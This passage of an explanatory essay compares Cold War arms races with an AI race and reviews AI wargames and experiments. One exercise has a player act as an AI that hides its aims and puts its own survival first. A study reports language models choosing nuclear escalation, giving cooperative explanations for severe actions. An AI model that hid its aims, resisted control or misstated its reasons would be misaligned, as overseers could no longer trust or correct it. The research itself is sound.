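By then the project no longer depended on its original purpose. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, asked to leave once he learned that Germany had given up, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers forbade him to tell anyone at the laboratory why he was going. Wellerstein says Rotblat was the only scientist there who left. *Rotblat Account* gives the reasons he heard from colleagues who shared his doubts but stayed. Most often they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared that leaving would harm their careers.

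The Manhattan Project did have another rival, the Soviet Union, but the project's leaders could not see it clearly. Soviet spies were passing on the project's secrets. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, an AI developer's main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, so the developer should not plan to leave safety work until just before it succeeds. Ord's conclusion counts against racing ahead and then using the lead to work on safety.

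### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The table shows how American estimates of the Soviet force changed.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental force, as estimated |
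|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| October 1963, looking back | 4 launchers for the first type of missile, all at one site |

The last figure, from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), leaves out launchers at the test range. Soviet leaders had found their first missile too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers and were waiting for a better one. The United States had meanwhile overtaken them, probably as early as 1959.

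The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) explains how the analysts went wrong. They had reliable evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but military planners needed them, so the analysts worked out what the Soviet Union could build and assumed that it would. When they found no missile sites, they decided that this did not prove there were none. Groves had reasoned the same way about Germany.

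Money and politics biased the estimates of Soviet missile numbers. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird compare the forecasts each armed service made in 1960 for mid-1961. The Air Force, which would receive many of the American missiles built in response, expected about 200 Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy expected about 50, which was still too many. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the overestimates by claiming that his factories were mass-producing missiles. He wanted the United States to fear him, and that fear led it to fund about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

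Satellite photographs largely settled the argument over the missile gap. The first fully successful satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by American U-2 spy planes. A year later, there were enough photographs to show that most of the suspected missile sites were not missile sites. The Air Force still dissented from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the estimate that discredited the missile gap, and insisted that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers.

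In both of these famous cases a state overestimated its rival, but states sometimes underestimate rivals too. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the test took place in August 1949. Secrecy makes both kinds of error more likely, but planners find it easier to defend having built too many weapons than too few.

### Do races cause accidents?

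In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined which of two theories better fitted American nuclear weapons accidents. One holds that an organisation can run a dangerous technology almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, train people well and build in backups. The other, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in any system whose parts affect each other quickly and in ways nobody foresaw.

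Sagan found many near misses in the nuclear record, though he had expected it to support the first theory because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to take off, and pilots in nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway. An officer stopped them by driving towards them, flashing his lights. At a missile base in Montana, crews hurrying the first Minuteman missiles into service improvised ways around the safeguards against an unauthorised launch.

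Precautions could create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule in Greenland so that, if the station went silent, the crew could tell whether it had been attacked. In 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed a few miles from the station. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the station, commanders might have mistaken the crash for an attack.

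Sagan's evidence fits Perrow's theory better, but it is less informative about racing. He did not compare countries in an arms race with countries outside one, and many of his cases come from a crisis, when forces were on high alert. Some of these weapons would have been dangerous even if only one country had nuclear weapons. The Montana case is the closest to the claim about AI races, because the crews took risks to have the missiles ready sooner.

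A Soviet disaster in October 1960 shows the effect of haste more directly. Engineers were rushing to test the R-16, the better missile the Soviet Union needed to match Khrushchev's boasts. They found faults after fuelling it but kept working on it instead of draining the tanks. An engine fired, and the explosion killed dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the rocket forces, who had been pressing for a launch. The government hid the cause for almost thirty years, so engineers elsewhere could not learn from it.

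### Can rivals stop?

The first attempt to end the nuclear race failed. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites the view that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. Later agreements worked better when the parties had less of a lead to protect and could check on each other.

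**The Washington Naval Treaty** of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The parties also scrapped many of these ships and, with a few exceptions, built no new ones for ten years. The treaty spared all five countries a naval race they could hardly afford after the First World War.

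The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch, and it was useless until it put to sea. The attachés could count ships but couldn't measure their tonnage, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers went well over the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons a ship. Competition also shifted to cruisers, because the treaty did not limit their number. Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The main limits, which had held for about fourteen years, ended with its departure at the end of 1936.

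**The strategic arms agreements of 1972** between the United States and the Soviet Union limited both missiles and defences against them. One agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, allowed each side only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. A side that could stop most of the other's missiles might be tempted to strike first, and the other side would build more missiles to get through. Limiting defences therefore gave each side less reason to respond to the other, which corresponds to a lower $k$ in Richardson's model.

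Satellites like those that had ended the missile gap made these agreements possible. Missile silos and large radars are easy to see from above, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. The United States caught at least one serious breach this way. In 1983 one of its satellites photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. But satellite images could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. The 1972 agreement did not limit warheads, and their number kept growing as both countries fitted more of them to each missile.

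**The Biological Weapons Convention**, also of 1972, went much further on paper, banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it provided for no inspections. Checking compliance would have been difficult in any case, because a factory can grow vaccines and anthrax in the same kind of tank, and a dangerous stock fits in a small building.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed infected meat, and some Western experts believed them, though American officials suspected the truth. Firm evidence of the programme came only after a senior Biopreparat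 scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force.

Most countries still seem to have kept to the ban, and the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. But nobody could check compliance, so a state determined to cheat could gain an advantage over rivals that had disarmed.

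### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, since it helps to know when a policy that worked for missiles would fail for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also accepts that no comparison is exact, but favours the nuclear one because hostile superpowers managed to reach agreements they could verify.

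The history of misjudgement applies best to AI, because AI developers also keep some of their work secret. Officials who find no sign of a secret superintelligence project will face the same problem as Groves. Many of the people who warn them about such a project will also gain from a larger budget or looser rules, as the Air Force did.

Stopping an AI race would be harder in at least two ways. The governments that met in Washington in 1922 owned the ships they agreed to scrap. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, so a government that wanted to keep a similar agreement would first have to make its own companies obey. Those companies also compete with each other at home, and would continue to even if rival governments trusted each other completely.

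AI also earns money, which weakens one of the restraints on an arms race. In Richardson's model, the economic burden of arms keeps a race from escalating indefinitely, and that burden helped persuade the naval powers to negotiate in Washington. A battleship brings in no revenue, but a company can use the income from one AI model to train the next. Giving up advanced AI would also be a greater loss, because a country would lose medical research and economic growth along with any weapons.

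Some parts of AI can be counted. The largest data centres are at least as visible as missile silos, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. In that respect, data centres are more like Biopreparat's laboratories. A finished model is a file that someone can copy, so even an accurate count of models could soon be out of date. A later section considers whether inspectors or special hardware could solve this.

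The most hopeful difference from past arms races is that advanced AI could endanger whoever builds it, whereas a missile mainly threatens the other side. Rendall and colleagues argue that this gives rivals a reason to share safety research. But Hatz notes from the history of nuclear cooperation that sharing complex safety technology requires a lot of trust, because it can expose secrets.

But danger to the builder doesn't always lead to restraint. The Sverdlovsk leak killed Soviet citizens, and the programme continued for more than a decade afterwards. It helps if people can work out the danger in advance. In 1942 some of the Manhattan Project's physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was not a realistic possibility and went ahead. AI developers have no comparable calculation for loss of control, so each can believe whatever estimate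 allows it to continue.

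## How does a tabletop exercise represent an AI race?

No past arms race is exactly like an AI race, so some researchers ask people to act one out. In a tabletop exercise, teams make decisions over several turns for real actors, such as the American government or Google's parent company Alphabet. After each turn, a facilitator works out what happened and tells the teams, who then decide what to do next.

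In a formal model, the modeller lists every possible move and its payoff. The teams in Armstrong's model can choose only how careful to be, so he and his co-authors could calculate each team's best choice and how it changes when enmity doubles. Players in an exercise can make moves that nobody listed in advance, such as blockading Taiwan or hiring away a rival's best researchers. But the designers can't calculate an equilibrium, and they can't easily change one condition and keep the rest the same, because different people will play the next game.

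Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, argue that role-play suits AI because the outcome depends on several parties' decisions, nobody has a good list of the options, and large organisations may have to work together. They also cite research on forecasting conflicts, in which people who acted out the parties predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in another party's position.

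### Types of game

Games differ in how much work they take. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe three sizes:

- **A decision game** takes an hour or two. Participants read about a situation, say what they would do and discuss their reasons. Their decisions usually have no effect on what happens next.
- **A tabletop exercise** takes longer, and the players' decisions can change the course of events. One facilitator can often run it alone.
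- **A full-scale wargame** lasts for days and takes months or even a year to plan. It needs many facilitators and note-takers, and often a separate group of umpires called a white cell. In return, it can model complicated interactions in much more detail.

Games also differ in purpose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a classification by Bartels, who divides games that inform policy into four types. Organisers use a system exploration game to learn how experts think a problem works and how it might develop. In an alternative conditions game, they vary the players' circumstances and compare their decisions, for example by running the same race with and without a treaty. They use an innovation game to find new options, and an evaluation game to judge what players do against a standard.

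All four types collect data. Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped to create, is mainly for teaching, although its designers also use it to explore possible futures. Its rules may therefore build in a lesson, which a game meant to test that lesson could not do.

### How Intelligence Rising developed

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first tried an AI role-play in July 2017 with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). For two years the exercise had almost no fixed rules. Players chose their own roles and actions, and the facilitator decided what happened as a result. Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic but not too conservative, with about one action in ten being something they thought only 10 percent likely.

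The designers turned this into a structured game at a workshop in 2019. Eight people played the American and Chinese presidents, their defence chiefs, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. During the pandemic the designers moved the game online and simplified its technology rules, then resumed playing in person in 2022. In 2023 they added a "policy tree" based on new research into governing advanced AI. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page lists five versions, including an educational board game.

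### The rules

The rules below are mainly those of the online version, which facilitators ran from 2020. A game lasts about four and a half hours on average.

Two of the four teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, usually one from each country. Most teams have two or three people. Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their choices without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator resolves them all together.

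**Choices.** Each team gets two policy actions a turn, which can be almost anything from a new law to a cyberattack. It also divides its AI research capacity, which represents researchers, data and computing power, among projects. If a team keeps its actions or research secret, the facilitator resolves them privately.

Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. The facilitator uses these scores to judge whether an action succeeds, often with a dice roll, and a successful action can raise a team's scores. Some actions are harder for some teams. For example, if the American government tries to nationalise a company, it may have to overcome opposition in Congress and a legal challenge from the company.

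**Technology.** Research advances along two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has four levels, and research at the highest level leads to radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or steam power did. This AI can be a single system that pursues goals or a broad collection of AI services. Safety research uses the same capacity as research on more powerful AI.

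New AI products have side effects, called "concerns", such as misinformation. Players can use their actions to reduce them. Unaddressed concerns and hostile acts between the two countries lower a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10.

**Elections.** Every second turn, a dice roll decides the American presidential election. The facilitator considers conditions such as unemployment, unrest and foreign interference.

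**Treaties.** If the teams agree to limit AI, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it is keeping the agreement. How easily a team can cheat depends on how much effort the parties put into verifying each other's compliance.

When a team is ready to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator usually asks whether it wants to wait because of safety concerns. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll decides whether its system is safe. When several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and the game ends badly if any system is unsafe.

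Each team has its own conditions for victory, and under some other conditions everyone loses. Because all the teams want to avoid that shared disaster, one team's gain can't always be another's loss, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum. Players therefore face the same conflict as the teams in Armstrong's model, who want to win but also want the winner's AI to be safe.

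### An invented turn

This example turn and its dice odds are invented, but the turn follows the rules above. Alphabet and Tencent are each one step away from radically transformative AI and have six units of research capacity each. A company rolls one die for every unit it puts into capability research and takes the step if at least one die shows a six.

During the negotiations, both companies promise to put three units into capability research and three into safety. That split would give each company a 42 percent chance of taking the step this turn and let it complete its safety research. But Alphabet's players suspect that Tencent will cheat, so they secretly put all six units into capability research, which raises their chance to 67 percent.

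The American government could have used a policy action to audit Alphabet, but it has already used both of its actions, one on job losses caused by an earlier AI product and the other on visas for foreign researchers. The Chinese government also doubts Alphabet's promise and secretly uses an action to break into the company's computers.

The facilitator rolls the dice. Alphabet gets a six and takes the step. The Chinese operation succeeds too, so the Chinese government discovers the deception and passes the stolen research to Tencent, which had kept its promise. Both companies can now deploy on the next turn, but only Tencent has done its safety research.

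Suppose a system is safe on a roll of 3 or more if its developer has done the safety research, and only on a 5 or 6 if it hasn't. If both companies deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{9},$$

or about 22 percent. It would have been 44 percent if both had done the research, and 67 percent if only one careful company had deployed. Alphabet could wait a turn to catch up on safety, but Tencent might then win.

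Alphabet skipped safety research to gain a lead, but the theft turned that lead into a tie. Secrecy also kept the American government from stepping in. Even without the secrecy, the agreement might have failed, because Tencent could have responded to Alphabet's choice by dropping its own safety research.

### What the rules assume

Each rule is also a claim about how the world works. The table makes these claims explicit.

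| Rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Only two governments and two companies play | A few actors with advanced AI, or power over those who build it, decide the outcome. |
| Teams choose at the same time and can act in secret | Rivals have to act before they know what the others are doing. |
| Each team has two policy actions a turn | Leaders can deal with only a few problems at once. |
| Teams can use cyber power to steal research | A technical lead is hard to protect. |
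| Research leads to radically transformative AI within a few turns | AI progress is fast, and its main stages are known in advance. |
| New products create concerns that someone has to manage | Companies outrun governments unless governments act early. |
| Unmanaged concerns and hostile acts lower one stability score | Domestic harms and international conflict add up to a single danger. |
| The United States holds elections and faces obstacles to nationalisation | American policy is less steady than Chinese policy, and American companies are harder to control. |
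| Teams can secretly break treaties | Agreements need verification to work. |
| Safety research competes with capability research | Care slows a developer down. |
| Every deployed system needs its own safety roll | Safety remains uncertain, and one failure can harm everyone. |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that they designed the game so that, unless governments act early on regulation or foresight, "companies will race ahead" and leave governments to deal with the consequences. This assumption may well be realistic, but it means that when companies outpace governments in the game, the outcome partly reflects what the designers already believed.

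The designers use only four teams because they found in early free-form games that actors who neither had advanced AI research nor governed it could do little to change the outcome. But the facilitator decided the result of every action in those games, so this finding may partly reflect the facilitators' view of which actors matter.

Avin and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their assumption of rapid progress was uncertain. They chose it partly because role-play is best at exploring large changes and partly because it made the game more exciting, and they told players about this bias after every game. The assumption is more plausible now that Anthropic has told investors it has met its threshold for automated AI research.

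The rules build in three of the four premises behind the claim that racing is dangerous: power helps a team win, safety research uses up capacity, and an unsafe system hurts everyone. The fourth premise, that rivals respond to each other, depends mostly on the players, so it is the one we can learn most about from how they behave.

The final safety roll depends on the facilitator's assumption about how safe an advanced system is. Nobody knows the real odds, and facilitators differ in how they make this judgment, so the same choices by the players could lead to a disaster under one facilitator and a good ending under another.

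### An exercise in which someone plays the AI

The AI Futures Project's exercise covers a shorter period in more detail. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, Ω Labs' announcement of a session in Montréal, starts the scenario in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. Participants play the US government, China, the company's leaders, its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and decides contested actions, rolling dice when the result is uncertain.

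A turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months. A session of three to four hours therefore covers two years at most, which is about what a single turn covers in Intelligence Rising. Players have time to argue over individual decisions in a crisis, but little time for slow remedies such as building trust or setting up a regulator.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in one of these exercises. He writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that he began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. His AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil.

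In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll at the end determines whether the AI is safe. If the roll comes at the start instead and sets the AI's values, a player can act as the AI, hiding its aims, bargaining with the other teams and exploiting their rivalry. But a person then has to stand in for a superintelligence, and Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than what a real one could devise.

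In Adler's exercise, AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI improves itself and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* was itself based partly on wargames, along with trends and expert feedback. Tabletop exercises also informed the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a later scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The forecasts and exercises influence each other, so agreement between them is not independent evidence that either is right.

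### A crisis meeting written in advance

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are much simpler. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. In the reported version, participants play senior members of the US National Security Council in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads a discussion of what the president should do.

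RAND writes the events of both turns in advance. The second turn usually makes the crisis worse, whatever the players recommended in the first. Nobody rolls dice to see whether the players' plan would have worked. Note-takers record what the players needed to know and which capabilities and plans they wished the government had. RAND calls this a tabletop exercise, but by the classification above it is closer to a decision game.

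One of RAND's scenarios, Two Moonshots, is about an AI race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. The players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

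Nobody plays China, so the exercise can show how American officials might react to news of a Chinese programme, but not how China would respond. It therefore leaves out the spiral at the centre of the security dilemma, in which each state's attempts to protect itself prompt the other to do the same.

This suits RAND's purpose, which Rich Girven, a member of the team, describes as "not prediction but preparedness". Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the programme's first year or so, and RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. Many concern other dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic and social disruption, played between April 2025 and May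 2026.

Other recent exercises also deal with the dangers of AI but not with a race. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 members of Congress practised responding to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks during a simulated crisis over Taiwan. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that leading AI companies are running their own war games.

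| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND's Two Moonshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays | Two governments and two companies | Governments, an AI company, the public and the AIs | Advisers to the American government |
| What is fixed in advance | The technologies and their side effects | The starting point and the forecast pace of AI progress | The events of both turns |
| Who decides outcomes | The facilitator, using scores and dice | The facilitator, using dice when unsure | The scenario's writers |
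| How AI safety enters | A dice roll at the end | Dice set the AI's values, and a player acts on them | The players discuss it |

All three designs start with a rival already in the race. To find out whether the rival makes players less careful, researchers would also have to run the same exercise without one, as an alternative conditions game.

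## What happens in these exercises, and how much does it prove?

The designers of Intelligence Rising ran 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe what usually happened.

The companies talked about safety from early on but neglected it until late in the game. They moved faster than the governments could respond, and most government policies dealt with problems that had already appeared. The teams tended to split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the trailing bloc often attacked the leading one. International agreements were rare, and teams often broke them. By turn four, about eight years into the story, the global stability score had typically fallen from 7 to 2 or 3.

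Almost every team that was ready to deploy radically transformative AI was offered the chance to wait for safety reasons, and none took it. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between the teams.

If real companies and governments behaved like the players in these games, the claim that racing makes AI less safe would be largely right. But the games are evidence about real decisions only if the players' choices produced the results and real decision-makers would choose similarly.

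### Three people's memories

The findings are the shared impressions of three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher. Alexander Saeri, an author who had not run any of the games, asked each to answer the same three questions separately. He then led a session in which they grouped their answers.

The facilitators filled in a form recording the main events for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. For many games, they had only their memories, and an invasion is easier to remember than a quiet game in which everyone kept an agreement. Words such as "often" and "rare" are therefore approximate.

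The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided which actions succeeded, and wrote the paper. They had compared experiences throughout the four years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all this, including that the facilitators push the story in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to.

The players were unusual too. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth, often through circles interested in AI risk. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes that risk very seriously. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

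This could bias the results in either direction. People who worry about AI risk should be more willing than most to delay a dangerous system, yet none did. However, they may also have expected a race and acted accordingly. A player who thinks technology executives are reckless will play a reckless executive, even if the player would be careful in that job.

The same problem affects the Chinese teams. Of the 35 in-person games, 21 were in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and none in China. The Chinese government's decisions in the game may mostly reflect what people in Western countries expect China to do.

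### What the rules decided

The players could choose freely, but the rules made some choices much more attractive than others. The table separates the two influences.

| Finding | What the rules contribute | What the players decide |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | New products create problems, and a government has only two policy actions a turn | Whether to act before the problems appear |
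| Stability collapses | Neglected problems and hostile acts lower the score | How hostile to be |
| Teams form national blocs | Each country usually has one government and one company | Whether to work with a foreign team instead |
| Companies leave safety until late | Safety research uses up capacity and matters most in the final dice roll | When to start |
| Agreements are rare and often fail | Making one uses up time and attention, and teams can cheat in secret | Whether to sign, and whether to cheat |
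| The trailing bloc attacks | A team that falls far behind may have no other way to win | Whether to attack |
| Nobody delays deployment | A rival may deploy first | Whether to wait |
| Good endings need coordination | Every deployed system needs its own safety roll | Whether to coordinate |

The last finding follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Each extra system adds another chance of disaster, so teams that agree to deploy only one reduce the risk even if nobody does extra safety work.

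The rules also explain much of the neglect of safety. A company in the game may lose nothing by postponing safety research until just before it deploys, because the roll that tests its system comes at the end. A real company that did this might have an accident before then, or find that the research takes longer than expected.

We learn more about the players from broken agreements, since no rule required them to cheat. But the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it was keeping its promises, and this may have given some players the idea of cheating.

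Gruetzemacher and colleagues give several reasons to take the games seriously. At least 39 of the 43 included some players with expert knowledge of AI, which they think made the decisions and stories more realistic. They justify the small number of teams by saying that only a few companies, and the states that govern them, have much power over how AI develops. They also defend the rule that companies move faster than governments with two historical examples. Car regulation took about a hundred years to bring death rates down to their lowest levels, and governments left social media unregulated for over a decade.

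These reasons make the game's stories more plausible, but a result that follows from a rule still adds no evidence for that rule.

The designers left games that used the research-based "policy tree" of 2023 out of the study. Comparing those games with the older ones could help explain why governments failed in the older games. If governments with the policy tree acted earlier or made more lasting agreements, the earlier failures may have come partly from a lack of ready-made ideas. If they still failed, the race itself would be a more likely cause.

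### Why did nobody wait?

Of the findings, the refusal to delay depends most on the players, because the facilitator put the choice to them directly. It is also unlikely to be a coincidence. If each of 40 teams had independently had a 10 percent chance of waiting, the chance that all 40 would go ahead would be only about 1.5 percent.

Going ahead was not always the obvious choice. In the previous section's invented example, a company's system had a one-third chance of being safe without safety research and a two-thirds chance with it. Suppose the company can do this research by waiting one turn, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Waiting is then the better choice unless the rival has more than a 50 percent chance of winning in that turn. Some teams may have been in races that close, but probably not all of them were.

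Players also have reasons to go ahead that a real company would not have. A disaster in the game does them no harm, and after four hours they probably want to see how the story ends. The decision comes at the end of the game, when a team no longer has to worry about its reputation or what its rivals will do next turn.

OpenAI and Anthropic did choose to slow down in 2026, but they delayed training models that they did not expect to settle the race, whereas the teams in the game were deciding whether to deploy the technology that could win it. The delays were also much shorter than the game's two-year turns. Anthropic's was six weeks, about 6 percent of a turn, and a company that would accept a delay of that length might well refuse one of two years.

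OpenAI's pauses followed alarming incidents involving its own models. The game gives teams less warning, because a single roll after deployment determines whether a team's most advanced system is safe. Real companies may therefore be more cautious than the players, at least if the warnings come early enough. No company has yet faced the choice the players faced, so the 2026 delays neither confirm nor refute the finding.

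### Attacks by the losing side

Katzke and Futerman cite the facilitators' impressions to support their argument that a state might attack a rival about to build superintelligence. The games do show that players whose state is losing often consider attacking and decide to do it. But many players were studying or working in AI governance, and some probably knew the argument already. If they attacked because they had read that a losing state would, their attacks are not independent evidence for the argument.

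Attacks occur in other exercises too. In one AI war game, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres, and with them much of the world's computing power. A game in Warsaw in September 2025 explored how such conflicts would affect people working on other causes. Nineteen leaders of the animal welfare movement played through the arrival of AGI, and moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts. Mass campaigns did badly because governments, fearing unrest when war was possible, cracked down on them. AI safety could lose the public's attention in the same way, although a single game shows only that the players and organisers found such an outcome plausible.

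In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied attacks under pressure by having language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

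Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had a deadline in the story. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. It was far more aggressive in games with a deadline, and won six out of eight. On Payne's severity scale, where a threat to launch a strategic nuclear strike scores 850 and all-out nuclear war scores 1,000, its typical peak rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

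A deadline resembles the point in an AI race when one side expects to lose for good. Players who were peaceful while they could still recover might become dangerous then. GPT-5.2's rivals concluded from its restraint that they could safely press their advantage, and some kept predicting restraint until the turn it struck. A government that has watched a trailing rival stay calm for years could make the same mistake.

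The experiment is too small to establish this. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's chances of winning, a difference at least as large would still occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The deadlines were also tied to particular stories, such as a government fighting for survival, so the difference could come from the story rather than the deadline.

The models' instructions may also have encouraged them to attack. One scenario's instructions to the rising power included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. Payne found similar reasoning in every game about a rising and a declining power, and counts it as support for the theory that such states act before the balance shifts. That support is weak if the models were repeating their instructions.

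Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, and no model chose any of them. The mildest option any model chose was returning to the starting position, which happened in about 7 percent of decisions. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a harsher one, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into total war. In both games, the model had chosen to escalate so far that an accident could be catastrophic. Developers who cut their safety margins in a race take a similar risk, since a mistake that would once have been harmless can become a disaster.

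No people played Payne's game, so we can't tell from it whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. Payne cites earlier research by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were considerably more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in how the researchers described the scenario had a large effect on the models.

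### Can language models stand in for people?

Exercises with human players are slow and expensive, while a language model can play thousands of games. Models would be very useful for studying AI races if they behaved as people do.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities. Three of its four simulations were about international tensions (in the Arctic, in the Middle East, and between the United States, China and Taiwan), and the fourth was about a wildfire. Each group of students played one country or organisation and, in each round, chose an economic, a security and a political action from menus of three to six options.

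In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, this fell to 16 to 33 percent. Choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, so the models' second-round choices were hardly better than chance. Agreement was highest in the wildfire simulation, where the actors had the least reason to compete.

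Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. The models had no rivals to react to, because the prompt asked a single model to make every country's decisions for both rounds in one answer. Their escalation resembles the spiral that makes arms races dangerous, but it may have happened because crises in stories usually get worse, or because the second round offered harsher options.

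The models' explanations stayed cooperative while their actions became more severe. About a third of the explanations cited mainly stability and de-escalation, although this category also included deterrence. Someone who read only the explanations could easily underestimate how severely a model would act.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested models in the two-player race game from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. An Unsafe move in this game is faster, but the winner can lose everything because of it. The table shows how often each kind of player chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

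| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
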